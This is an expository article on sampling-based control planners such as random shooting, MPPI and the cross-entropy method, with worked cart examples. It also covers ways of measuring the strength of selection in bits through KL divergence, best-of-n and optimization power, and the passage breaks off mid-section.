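# Sampling-Based Planners in Control: How MPPI and the Cross-Entropy Method Generate and Test Plans

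## What a sampling-based planner does at each control step

Sampling-based planning is a method of automatic control in which a computer decides what a machine should do next by simulating many possible courses of action. At each control step, the controller generates a batch of random action sequences, predicts where each one would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the beginning of a good one. It then observes where the machine actually ended up and searches again. The two main methods are model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM). Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, notes that sampling works with arbitrary dynamics and cost functions, whereas classical numerical solvers can get stuck or not apply at all when the cost has kinks, jumps or many local optima.

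### Random shooting

The simplest planner of this type is random shooting, and a few terms are enough to describe it. A *plan*, or candidate, is a sequence of actions, and the *horizon* is the number of steps it covers. The *model* is whatever predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It may be a physics simulator or a neural network trained on recorded data; a learned model also goes by the name of world model. The *cost* is the number that the planner tries to make small (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed). The *proposal distribution* is the distribution from which the planner draws its candidates. One control step then goes like this:

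1. Read the current state.
2. Draw *n* plans from the proposal distribution.
3. Run each plan through the model, starting from the current state. This is a rollout.
4. Add up the cost along each predicted path.
5. Execute the first action of the plan with the lowest total, and go back to 1.

Take a cart on a straight track, standing still at 0 m, with a target at 4 m. The controller pushes it once a second. In the model, a push of size *a* adds *a* metres per second to the velocity, and the cart then travels for one second at its new velocity. The horizon is three pushes. The cost is the distance from the target at the end of each second, summed over the three seconds. Suppose the planner draws these four plans:

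| Plan | Pushes | Predicted positions (m) | Predicted cost | True cost on a slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, 0 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | 8 |
| B | +2, 0, −1 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0, +1, +1 | 0, 1, 3 | 8 | 13 |
| D | −1, +1, +2 | −1, −1, 1 | 13 | 18 |

The controller picks plan B, which has the lowest predicted cost, 3. Plan B overshoots the target in the last second, but that hardly matters because the controller executes only the first push, +2, and then draws four new plans.

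In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) ran this loop on simulated swimming and walking robots, with a neural network as the model. To make the robots follow a path, they drew 5,000 candidates of five steps (0.75 seconds of simulated time) for a swimmer, 1,000 of ten steps (0.1 seconds) for a two-legged runner, and 7,000 of fifteen steps (0.3 seconds) for a four-legged "ant". They trained each model for this task only once, on data from random movements, and the controller could still steer the robots along curves and through U-turns. A new task required a new reward function but no retraining, which is much of the appeal of planning with a model.

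The proposal distribution can have more structure than plain noise. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), the planner drew 128 plans of 100 steps each, and every plan consisted of a random number of turns in one direction followed by steps straight ahead. No single plan of this form can go around a corner, but the agent still can, because it executes only the first few steps of the best plan before drawing a new batch.

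### Replanning, and how far to look ahead

In *receding-horizon control*, which control engineers usually call model predictive control, the planner plans several steps ahead, executes only the first action or first few, and plans again from the new state. The main benefit is that prediction errors have little time to accumulate. Suppose the cart's track runs slightly uphill, so that the cart loses half a metre per second of velocity every second, and the model leaves this out. After the first push of plan B, the cart is at 1.5 m instead of the 2 m the model predicted. The next search starts from 1.5 m.

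Planners differ in how much of a plan they execute before searching again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot controller that executes only the first action. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues executed all 25 time steps of the plan. Several of their test tasks allowed 50 steps in total, so the planner searched twice per trial in those tasks. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) keeps the same architecture and planner but replans after five steps.

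A planning horizon can be too short or too long. Nagabandi and colleagues found that too short a horizon hurt performance, perhaps because the controller greedily entered states from which it could not recover. Long horizons also hurt performance for the two-legged runner. When the researchers ran the learned model forward 100 steps, its predictions of some quantities, such as the robot's forward position, drifted from the true values, so a planner with a long horizon was comparing plans using unreliable predictions. Classical model predictive control often handles the far future with a carefully designed cost on the final state and constraints that guarantee stability. Sampling-based planners accept any cost function, but Honda notes that the framework itself does not guarantee stability.

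### Predicted cost and true cost

A plan's *predicted cost* is its cost in the model, and its *true cost* is its cost when the machine executes it. The last column of the table gives the true costs on the sloping track for plans executed in full. Every plan's true cost is 3 or 5 higher than predicted, but the order stays the same, so B is still the right choice. A planner can tolerate a good deal of this kind of error because it needs the model only to rank the plans.

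Errors that favour particular plans do more damage. Suppose the cart is back on a level track, but its wheels spin without gripping at any push above 1.5, which the model again leaves out. Plan A now costs 5, as the model predicts. Plan B leaves the cart standing for two seconds and then sends it backwards, for a true cost of 13. The planner still picks B because the model underestimates its cost, a failure called model exploitation. Replanning doesn't help here either. The cart has not moved, so the controller reads the same state as before, and if it draws the same four plans, it will spin the wheels again.

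Such errors are hard to avoid with learned models, because a random search generates plans that nobody has executed. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) notes that planners using a recent group of world models need predictions for action sequences unlike any in the training data, and that these predictions are unreliable. The scoring can also be wrong. Nagabandi and colleagues gave their planner the actual reward function, so only the dynamics could be mistaken, but in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* a learned reward model scores the predicted future, and it can make errors too.

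### From random shooting to MPPI and CEM

Random shooting wastes most of its samples. According to Honda, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities to choose. If a good plan needs every push to fall in the right tenth of its range, one random plan in a thousand will work for a horizon of three pushes, and one in ten billion for a horizon of ten. Real tasks are less strict than this. In *Predictive Sampling*, Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) built an elementary sampling planner, mostly for teaching, and found it "surprisingly competitive" with established methods on simulated robots. Still, most current systems use one of two refinements of random shooting.

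MPPI draws candidates by adding noise to the current plan, then moves the plan to a weighted average of all the candidates, giving better-scoring candidates more weight. CEM keeps the few best-scoring candidates, fits a new proposal distribution to them, draws new candidates from it, and repeats this for several rounds.

MPPI is common where the model takes little compute and the controller has to be fast. It is one of the standard controllers in Nav2, the navigation software for the open-source robot platform ROS 2. By default, Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* draws 1,000 candidates of 56 steps, each covering 2.8 seconds, and scores them with a sum of hand-written terms, including ones for obstacles, progress along the path and distance to the goal. The example configuration in its documentation uses 2,000 candidates at 30 control steps a second, or about 3.4 million simulated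 steps every second. The controller can run at more than 100 control steps a second on a modest, years-old Intel processor. MathWorks added an MPPI controller to its commercial robotics software in the first release of 2026, according to its *Introduction to Model Predictive Path Integral (MPPI) Controller*. *Dense Temporal Motion Retargeting for Legged Robots* (2026) uses MPPI to choose a legged robot's motor commands and, at the same time, the pace at which it follows a recorded motion.

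CEM is the usual choice for planning with large learned world models. The cost there is often just the distance between the model's prediction of the final state and an image of the goal, both encoded as lists of numbers. Maes and colleagues drew 300 candidates per round, kept 30, and ran up to 30 rounds. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* that 30 such rounds, with five model steps per candidate, require 45,000 runs of the neural network for a single plan. They add that with bigger models, one planning step can take tens of seconds even on high-end graphics processors. The settings vary with the task. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports fifteen rounds of 300 candidates for robot-arm planning but a single round of 120 for a navigation task, which is very nearly random shooting. One round is enough for navigation because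 the planner assumes a straight path and so has only one action to choose.

Refinement makes planning in many dimensions easier, but it remains difficult. In *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020) used CEM to steer a point past an obstacle, with 20 candidates per round. CEM's reward fell sharply when they raised the number of action dimensions from 2 to 20. They explain that a gradient-based planner can use each rollout to work out which way to change every action, while CEM receives only the rollout's total reward.

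### How far selection moves the distribution

All these planners draw plans from one distribution and end up choosing from another. Two standard quantities describe the difference. Write *p* for the probability of a plan under the proposal distribution and *q* for the probability that the planner chooses it. The *density ratio* *q*/*p* gives how many times likelier a plan is after selection than before it. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of that ratio, over the plans that the planner chooses:

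$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{\text{plans}} q\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

With natural logarithms the result is in nats, with logarithms to base 2 in bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

In the cart example, if A, B, C and D are the only plans, the proposal distribution gives each a probability of 1/4, and the planner always compares all four, then it chooses B every time. The density ratio is 4 for B and 0 for the others. The KL divergence is log 4, which is 2 bits (1.39 nats), equivalent to halving the options twice, from four plans to one.

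A gentler planner might choose B half the time, A a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The density ratios are then 2 for B, 1 for A, and 1/2 for C and D. In bits, the average is

$$\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac14\log_2 1+\tfrac18\log_2\tfrac12+\tfrac18\log_2\tfrac12=\tfrac12+0-\tfrac18-\tfrac18=\tfrac14,$$

or 0.17 nats. So this planner, which still picks the best plan twice as often as chance would, applies an eighth of the selection of the first one.

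The order of the two distributions matters. If we average under *p* instead of *q*, the first planner's divergence is infinite, because the proposal distribution produces three plans that the planner never chooses. KL divergence measures *optimization pressure*, meaning how far selection by score moves the distribution of chosen plans away from the proposal distribution. It does not measure whether the move was good, because that depends on the true costs, which are not in the formula. A planner that always picked D, the worst plan, would also have a divergence of 2 bits.

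### A search inside a controller

The wheel-spinning cart does very well by one standard and very badly by another. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) gives a reason to keep the two standards apart by distinguishing two kinds of optimizer. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each, and output one. The prototype is a search algorithm such as simulated annealing, which tries one solution after another and gradually settles on good ones. Trying a bad option wastes time but does no other harm, because only the final output counts. A *control* process gets a single path through the world. Demski's prototype is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes changes which turns it can make later.

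The strength of a selection process is fairly easy to measure because the options are explicit. One can compare the output with an option picked at random, for example by computing the KL divergence from the proposal distribution. A controller has no such obvious baseline. It took only one path, so any estimate of how small a target it hit depends on what one assumes it could have done instead.

A sampling-based planner is a controller with a search inside it. Demski's example of this structure is a chess program. The program is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it finds its moves by examining a great many positions that never occur on the board. A sampling-based planner does well as a selector if it finds plans that score well in its model, and as a controller if things go well in the real environment. Demski compares this difference to the one between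 a map and the territory. The cart's planner found the plan that scored best of the four in its model, but the cart's wheels spun in the real environment.

The nesting can go further, because a clever search behaves somewhat like a controller itself. It has to choose which options to try next, and every trial uses computing time. CEM, for example, uses the results of each round to determine where to search in the next.

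Demski is not sure what the distinction between selection and control divides. It may separate offline processes, where only the end result matters, from online ones, where every step matters, but evolution by natural selection looks like a selection process and runs online. By the end of the essay, Demski leans towards the view that selection and control are different types of analysis more than different types of object, but is "still somewhat confused". This doubt matters little for sampling-based planners, because one can analyse the same program as a search, measured by predicted cost, and as a controller, measured by true cost.

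The model connects the two measurements, and there is good evidence that a better model brings better control. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and used CEM to plan with them, in simulation and on a real robot arm. They kept the planner's settings fixed for each robot, except for the horizon, which varied for some tasks. Success on the real arm rose with model size. In tasks that involved moving an object, the arm often opened its gripper by accident and dropped the object when it used the smaller models, but it held on with models of 2 billion parameters or more.

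The reverse experiment keeps the model fixed and strengthens the search inside the controller. Adding candidates to a batch can never raise its lowest predicted cost, so random shooting with more samples always does at least as well by the measure used to select plans. Whether the true cost also falls depends on what kinds of plans the extra search finds and how inaccurate the model's predictions are for them.

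## How many samples amount to how much selection

A planner that draws 300 candidates selects more strongly than one that draws 30, but by much less than a factor of ten. Comparing them requires a unit, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed the bit. Rank all possible outcomes from best to worst, and let *t* be the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome that occurred. The *optimization power* behind that outcome is

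$$\log_2\frac{1}{t}\ \text{bits}.$$

An outcome in the best thousandth is worth about 10 bits, and one in the best millionth about 20.

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. Counting doesn't work with infinitely many outcomes, so the paper uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen without optimization. The share *t* becomes the default probability of doing at least as well as the outcome achieved. For a sampling-based planner, the natural default is the proposal distribution, with plans in place of outcomes, ranked by predicted cost. In the cart example with four equally likely plans, B is worth 2 bits, A 1 bit, C 0.4 bits and D nothing. Only the order of the plans matters, so B would be worth 2 bits whether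 the next-best plan had a predicted cost of 3.01 or 300.

### Three answers for one choice

Random shooting is a case of *best-of-n*, which means drawing *n* candidates and keeping the one with the best score. There are three reasonable ways to measure this selection in bits, and for *n* = 300 they give 8.2, 9.1 and 6.8.

The simplest answer is log₂ *n* bits, because the planner narrows *n* candidates down to one. This gave 2 bits for the cart's four plans and gives 8.2 bits for 300 plans. This answer treats the batch as if it contained every possible plan. The batch is usually a small sample from a much larger set, so the other two answers compare the chosen plan with the whole proposal distribution.

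The *expected tail measure* is the average of Yudkowsky's figure over many batches. Assume that no two plans have exactly the same score. A random plan then has a one-in-ten chance of being in the best tenth, a one-in-a-hundred chance of being in the best hundredth, and so on, so its *t* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It follows that ln(1/*t*) exceeds a value *s* with probability e^(−*s*). The lifetime of a light bulb that never ages has the same distribution, with an average of 1. Keeping the best of *n* plans is like waiting for the last of *n* bulbs to fail. The first failure comes after 1/*n* on average. The remaining bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(*n*−1), and so on until the last bulb fails after

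$$H_n=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\;\approx\;\ln n+0.577.$$

This sum is the *n*th harmonic number. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits, giving 9.1 bits for *n* = 300.

The third answer is the KL divergence of the chosen plan's distribution from the proposal distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the density ratio for continuous scores: best-of-*n* makes a plan *n*(1−*t*)^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. The factor *n* is there because any of the *n* draws could be this plan, and the rest is the probability that the other *n*−1 draws are all worse. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen plans. For a chosen plan, 1−*t* is the largest of *n* uniform random numbers, and its logarithm averages −1/*n*. So

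$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For *n* = 300 this is 4.71 nats, or 6.8 bits.

The density ratio is highest for the very best plans, where it approaches *n*, so log₂ *n* is a ceiling on the KL divergence. The divergence is an average, and for large *n* it lies about 1.4 bits below that ceiling because the winner of a batch is often not one of the very best plans. In 37% of batches, none of the 300 candidates belongs to the best 300th of the proposal distribution. A planner that always chose at random from that best 300th would have a divergence of exactly log₂ 300. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a procedure that does this by drawing until a candidate passes a fixed threshold. If a share *w* of the proposal distribution passes, the divergence is ln(1/*w*) nats and the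 search takes 1/*w* draws on average. The divergence can be estimated without knowing *w*. If a search ended at draw number *M*, the harmonic number *H* with index *M*−1 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence in nats.

The tail measure is the highest of the three because a lucky batch occasionally contains a plan with an extremely small *t*, which raises the average of log₂(1/*t*). Even with no selection, when a single plan is drawn at random, the tail measure averages 1.44 bits, while the KL divergence is 0.

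The ceiling guarantees that if one plan in a million exploits a particular flaw in the model, at most 300 in a million chosen plans will, however good the flaw makes them look. The tail measure roughly indicates how hard it would be to match a result by luck, and it applies to any search, even one that draws no random samples. The KL divergence is the best of the three for comparing selection rules that use the same proposal distribution. It also limits how much the average score can rise and how much anything that depends on the plan can change.

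### When the KL formula is too high

Language-model researchers, whose candidates are answers to a prompt, had often treated ln *n* − (*n*−1)/*n* as the exact divergence of best-of-*n*. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-*n* returns the worse output only if all *n* draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore approaches ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, from below. With ten draws it is already 0.99 bits, while the formula gives 2.0. With 300 draws it is still about 1 bit, while the formula gives 6.8.

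The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in a batch. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n*−1)δ nats. For a set of equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off when *n* reaches roughly the number of outputs. The divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The divergence soon settles near 2 bits, as if only the four common outputs existed, and rises again when *n* approaches 10,000 and the batches begin to include the rare one.

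Planners that add Gaussian noise to continuous actions almost never draw the same plan twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formula from the same exponential distributions as in the light-bulb argument. It shows that the formula is exact for infinitely many outputs if their scores are all different and have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. The formula can still fail when many plans have the same cost. Suppose the cost is 0 if the robot reaches the goal and 1 if it does not, and one random plan in a hundred succeeds. Best-of-300 then finds a successful plan in 95% of batches, and its divergence is 6.0 bits instead of the 6.8 the formula gives. The divergence cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, however many plans are sampled, because the search cannot favor one successful plan over another.

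### Each bit buys less score

Once *n* is large, doubling the number of candidates adds one bit by all three measures, but the score improves by less each time. The last column of the table shows how far the best of *n* scores lies above the mean on average, assuming that the scores of random plans follow a Gaussian distribution.

| Candidates | log₂ *n* (bits) | Tail measure (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Average best score (standard deviations) |
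|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 2.51 |
| 300 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 3.85 |

The share of a Gaussian distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like e^(−*z*²/2). The best of *n* draws should lie about where that share is 1/*n*, which gives *z* ≈ √(2 ln *n*). This approximation is somewhat high for realistic batches (3.4 instead of 2.88 for 300 candidates), but it shows that the best score rises more slowly as *n* grows. Going from one candidate to two raises the average best score by 0.56 standard deviations. Going from 100 to 200 raises it by 0.24, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a thousand more simulations and raises it by 0.19.

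No other selection rule with the same divergence could do much better than best-of-300. Mroueh shows that if the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation σ, a selection rule with divergence *D* (in nats) can raise the average score by at most √(2*D*) σ. At the divergence of best-of-300, this limit is 3.07 standard deviations, and best-of-300 reaches 2.88. The same inequality implies that a gain of 2.88 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 6.0 bits. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reports a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant to count only this minimum as optimization. Under this definition, best-of-300 performs 6.0 bits of optimization, and the remaining 0.8 bits change the distribution without improving the average score.

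The square-root law depends on the tail of the score distribution. With an exponential tail, which is heavier than a Gaussian one, each doubling of the number of samples would improve the expected best score by the same amount. Planning costs often have a lower bound, because a distance to a target cannot be negative. Once the batch reliably contains a plan that ends almost at the target, adding candidates can barely lower the best cost.

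### How much reaches the first action

A planner in receding-horizon control selects an entire plan but may execute only its first action. The *data-processing inequality* states that discarding part of a random quantity, or processing it further, can never increase a KL divergence. For plans, this follows from splitting the divergence into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{plan})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{first action})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{rest, given the first action}).$$

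Choosing the best of 300 samples shifts the distribution of the executed action by at most 6.8 bits. The actual shift depends on how much the first action affects the score.

In the cart example, suppose the pushes are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution and the score is the cart's velocity after ten pushes. Each push matters equally because velocity is their sum. Best-of-300 raises the average total by 2.88 standard deviations of the total, but the average of each push by only 0.91 standard deviations of that push. The first push's divergence is 0.6 bits, less than a tenth of the plan's. When the proposal distribution draws actions independently, their individual divergences add up to at most the plan's, so the average action in a long plan can have only a small share of the plan's divergence.

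The first action can have a far larger divergence than the average action. Suppose the plan has three pushes and the score is the sum of the cart's positions after each second. An early push keeps moving the cart in every later second, so the three pushes count with weights 6, 3 and 1. The first push then has a divergence of about 5.0 bits, the second 1.2 and the third 0.1. The navigation planner described earlier has only one action to choose, so that action would get all 6.8 bits.

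Planners that execute more of each plan lose less of the search's divergence. Maes and colleagues ran a planner that executed all 25 time steps of each plan before searching again, so the full divergence reached the robot. Even when only a fraction of a bit reaches the robot, the shifts can accumulate because the controller searches again at the next step. A small divergence can also have large consequences. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely beforehand, setting it correctly takes one bit.

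### The proposal and the size of the plan

For continuous scores, the KL formula doesn't depend on the proposal distribution or the length of the plan, so 300 draws apply 6.8 bits of selection whether a plan has one number or a thousand. But a longer plan can need more selection. In the earlier example, where every push must fall in the right tenth of its range, each push requires 3.3 bits, so a good plan requires 10 bits for three pushes and 33 for ten. A batch of 300 contains a good three-push plan about a quarter of the time, and a good ten-push plan about once in 33 million batches.

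For unstable machines, such as quadrotors and walking robots, the number of samples needed also grows with the horizon, because small deviations build up. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (Pan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for unstable linear systems with quadratic costs. If a deviation can grow by a factor *a* per step, the number of samples needed to find one low-cost plan over *H* steps grows like *a*^(2*H*−2). With *a* = 1.2, each extra step adds about half a bit of selection, so going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the number of samples by roughly 1,500. The number grows this quickly even when the candidates are random variations on the best possible plan.

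Their solution is to change the proposal distribution by replacing independent noise with noise that is correlated across time steps. They show that, with the right correlations, this is equivalent to letting a feedback controller correct each simulated path as it unfolds. For linear systems, the required number of samples then no longer depends on the horizon. A plan that took 20 bits of selection to find under the old proposal may take only one or two under the new one, although its cost is the same. Work previously done by the search is now done in designing the feedback controller, and measuring the search alone leaves it out.

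Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, reach a similar conclusion for weighted averages. MPPI with infinitely many samples would return the mean of a certain target distribution, and they bound the error from using only *M* samples. To keep this bound fixed, *M* must grow in proportion to both the number of values in the plan and the average density ratio between the target and the proposal distribution. The density ratio is usually the bigger problem, because its average is at least e^*D* for a target that is *D* nats away. So the number of samples grows exponentially with the amount of selection, just as best-of-*n* gets only about ln *n* nats out of *n* draws. They simulated a four-jointed arm, planning five steps (20 values) with 500 to 50,000 samples. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*M*, and it was consistently smaller when the proposal was centred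 on a near-optimal plan than on zero. Honda adds that a steep cost landscape, such as one where many samples hit obstacles, also raises the number of samples needed. Since these factors interact, the number is hard to predict.

With softer selection rules, even the divergence depends on the proposal. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of best-of-*n* that picks a candidate at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In numerical examples of this rule, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) finds that the divergence is small when high-scoring outputs are common under the proposal and larger when they are rare.

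The number of bits is closely tied to the number of draws only in blind search. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes *power*, how improbable the result is, from *effort*, how much searching it took. In best-of-*n*, each determines the other. Yudkowsky points out that most optimizers produce results far rarer than their number of trials would suggest; shuffling letters a trillion times would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. A planner that uses its early candidates to learn where to draw later ones can likewise get more bits than blind search from the same number of simulations.

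### A baseline for the whole controller

The proposal distribution is a baseline only for the search. *Selection vs Control* objects that a baseline for the whole controller requires someone to decide what would have happened without it.

In the cart example, the divergence depends heavily on the choice of default distribution. Suppose that over many runs from the same state, the controller's first push follows a Gaussian distribution with mean +2 and standard deviation 0.1. Its divergence from random pushes with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is 5.5 bits, which drops to 4.3 bits if the random pushes have a standard deviation of 2. The divergence is infinite if the default is a cart that nobody pushes, because a push near +2 never happens there. It is zero if the default is another controller that behaves in the same way. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding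 the right default distribution is basically the entire problem.

A better formula is unlikely to remove the difficulty. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list six desirable properties for a measure of optimization. For example, it should not change when all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, and it should be zero when expected utility stays the same. They prove that any measure with all six is expected utility on a different scale. For a controller, that would mean reporting its average true cost, which is sensible but is not a count of bits.

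They also leave open how to measure the selection in a sequence of choices, though they think the figures for independent choices should probably be added together. A planner's successive searches are usually not independent, because each one starts from the plan the previous one found. The proposal distribution then already contains part of the earlier selection, and measuring only the latest search misses that part.

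## Temperature in MPPI, from averaging to picking the best

Best-of-*n* has one setting, the number of candidates. MPPI also has a temperature, λ, which controls how strongly the planner favours low-cost candidates. A very high λ makes MPPI average all its candidates almost equally, while a very low λ makes it pick the best one, as random shooting does.

### One control step

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, describe the algorithm as they used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track, where they also compared it with CEM. The controller keeps a current plan, and at each control step it does the following:

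1. Add Gaussian noise to the current plan, independently for each of *N* candidates.
2. Run each candidate through the model and add up its cost *S*.
3. Give each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−*S*/λ), scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
4. Replace the current plan with the weighted average of the candidates.
5. Execute the first action, and shift the rest forward to serve as the current plan at the next step.

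In practice, step 3 first subtracts the lowest sampled cost from every *S*. This cancels out of the weights but keeps them from all rounding to zero when costs are high. Williams and colleagues also smooth the new plan because averaging random samples makes the controls jitter. Their controller ran at 40 steps a second and tested 1,200 candidates of 2.5 seconds each at every step, so it evaluated the car's dynamics about 4.8 million times a second.

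The cart's four plans from the first example had predicted costs of 5, 3, 8 and 13. At λ = 2, plan B gets a weight of 0.69, A 0.25, C 0.06 and D 0.005. The weighted average of the plans is +1.62, +0.31, −0.62, so the controller's first push is 1.62 instead of plan B's 2. This averaged plan was not one of the candidates, and the planner never scored it in the model. Its predicted cost would have been 3.7, worse than plan B's 3.

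Williams and colleagues call λ the "inverse temperature", so when they warn against raising the temperature too high, they mean making λ too small. Most current work instead calls λ itself the temperature. In *OA-MPPI* (2026), for example, lowering the temperature λ from infinity to zero takes the planner from averaging all candidates to greedily picking the best.

### Where the exponential weights come from

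Williams and colleagues derive the weights from a lower bound on cost. Let *p* be the proposal distribution and *S* the predicted cost of a plan. The *free energy* is

$$F=\ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-S/\lambda}\right].$$

Now take any other distribution *q* over plans. The average under *p* equals an average under *q* if we multiply each term by *p*/*q*. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

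$$F=\ln \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-S/\lambda}\,\frac{p}{q}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[-\frac{S}{\lambda}-\ln\frac{q}{p}\right].$$

Multiplying by −λ reverses the inequality and gives

$$-\lambda F\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[S]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The left side does not depend on *q*, so no distribution can bring the sum on the right below it. The two sides are equal when the quantity inside the logarithm is the same for every plan, which happens for

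$$q^*=\frac{p\,e^{-S/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-S/\lambda}]}.$$

This *tilted distribution* is therefore the best compromise between low expected cost and staying close to the proposal. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026) show in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that no other distribution does as well, because any other *q* exceeds the bound by exactly λ times its KL divergence from *q*\*. Williams and colleagues write that plans drawn from *q*\* have a lower expected cost than those from any other distribution, but this is true only if the cost includes the KL term. Without that term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the lowest-cost plan.

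MPPI cannot draw from *q*\* directly, so it draws from the proposal and uses the weights to correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. With infinitely many candidates, the weighted average equals the mean of *q*\*.

The KL term can also act as a penalty on control effort. Between two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in units of the noise. If *p* is centred on doing nothing, λ times the divergence is a quadratic penalty on control effort, which control engineers often include in the cost function anyway. Lowering λ then both sharpens the selection and weakens the penalty on effort. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues centre *p* part of the way between doing nothing and the current plan. If they centre it on the current plan, the penalty applies only to changes of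 plan, which makes the motion smoother.

### Temperature as the price of divergence

Instead of fixing λ, one can fix how far selection may move the distribution. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, minimize expected cost subject to a KL divergence of at most ε from the previous proposal. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number η, and then find the η that makes the solution use up the budget. The objective becomes

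$$\mathbb{E}_q[S]+\eta\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-\varepsilon\big),$$

which is the sum from the previous derivation with η in place of λ, minus a constant. Their method can also set a minimum for the spread of the new distribution. When that second constraint has no effect, the weights are exactly those of MPPI. The temperature is thus the price of divergence: at the optimum, a little more KL budget lowers the expected cost by λ per nat.

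When the cost is linear and the noise Gaussian, the whole calculation has a closed form. Suppose the cost is *c*ᵀ*v*, where *v* is the noise added to the plan and has covariance Σ. Tilting shifts the Gaussian by −Σ*c*/λ and leaves its shape alone. The expected cost falls by *c*ᵀΣ*c*/λ, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,p)=\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma c}{2\lambda^2}.$$

Halving λ therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. In the earlier example where the score was the sum of the cart's positions, the three pushes had weights 6, 3 and 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, *c*ᵀΣ*c* is 36 + 9 + 1 = 46. At λ = 10, the target shifts the pushes by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its divergence from the proposal is 0.23 nats. At λ = 5, the shifts are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the divergence is 0.92 nats.

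The variance of the cost among the candidates is *c*ᵀΣ*c*. If σ is the standard deviation, a divergence of *D* nats gives a gain of exactly √(2*D*) σ, the most that any selection rule can achieve under Mroueh's inequality.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the costs. Multiplying every cost by ten changes the weights in the same way as dividing λ by ten. With a fixed λ, the strength of selection also changes as the controller moves. On open ground, where the candidates' costs differ little, the controller stays near its current plan, but selection becomes much stronger when obstacles spread the costs apart. Walker and colleagues avoid this by fixing ε and recomputing η at every update. In tests on swinging up a pole on a cart and backing up a truck with a trailer, their method converged faster than a similar planner that set λ by a rule of thumb, particularly with few samples or few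 iterations.

### Three candidates at three temperatures

As an example, three candidates have predicted costs of 0, 1 and 2. Their *effective sample size*, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 3 if the weights are equal and 1 if a single candidate has all the weight.

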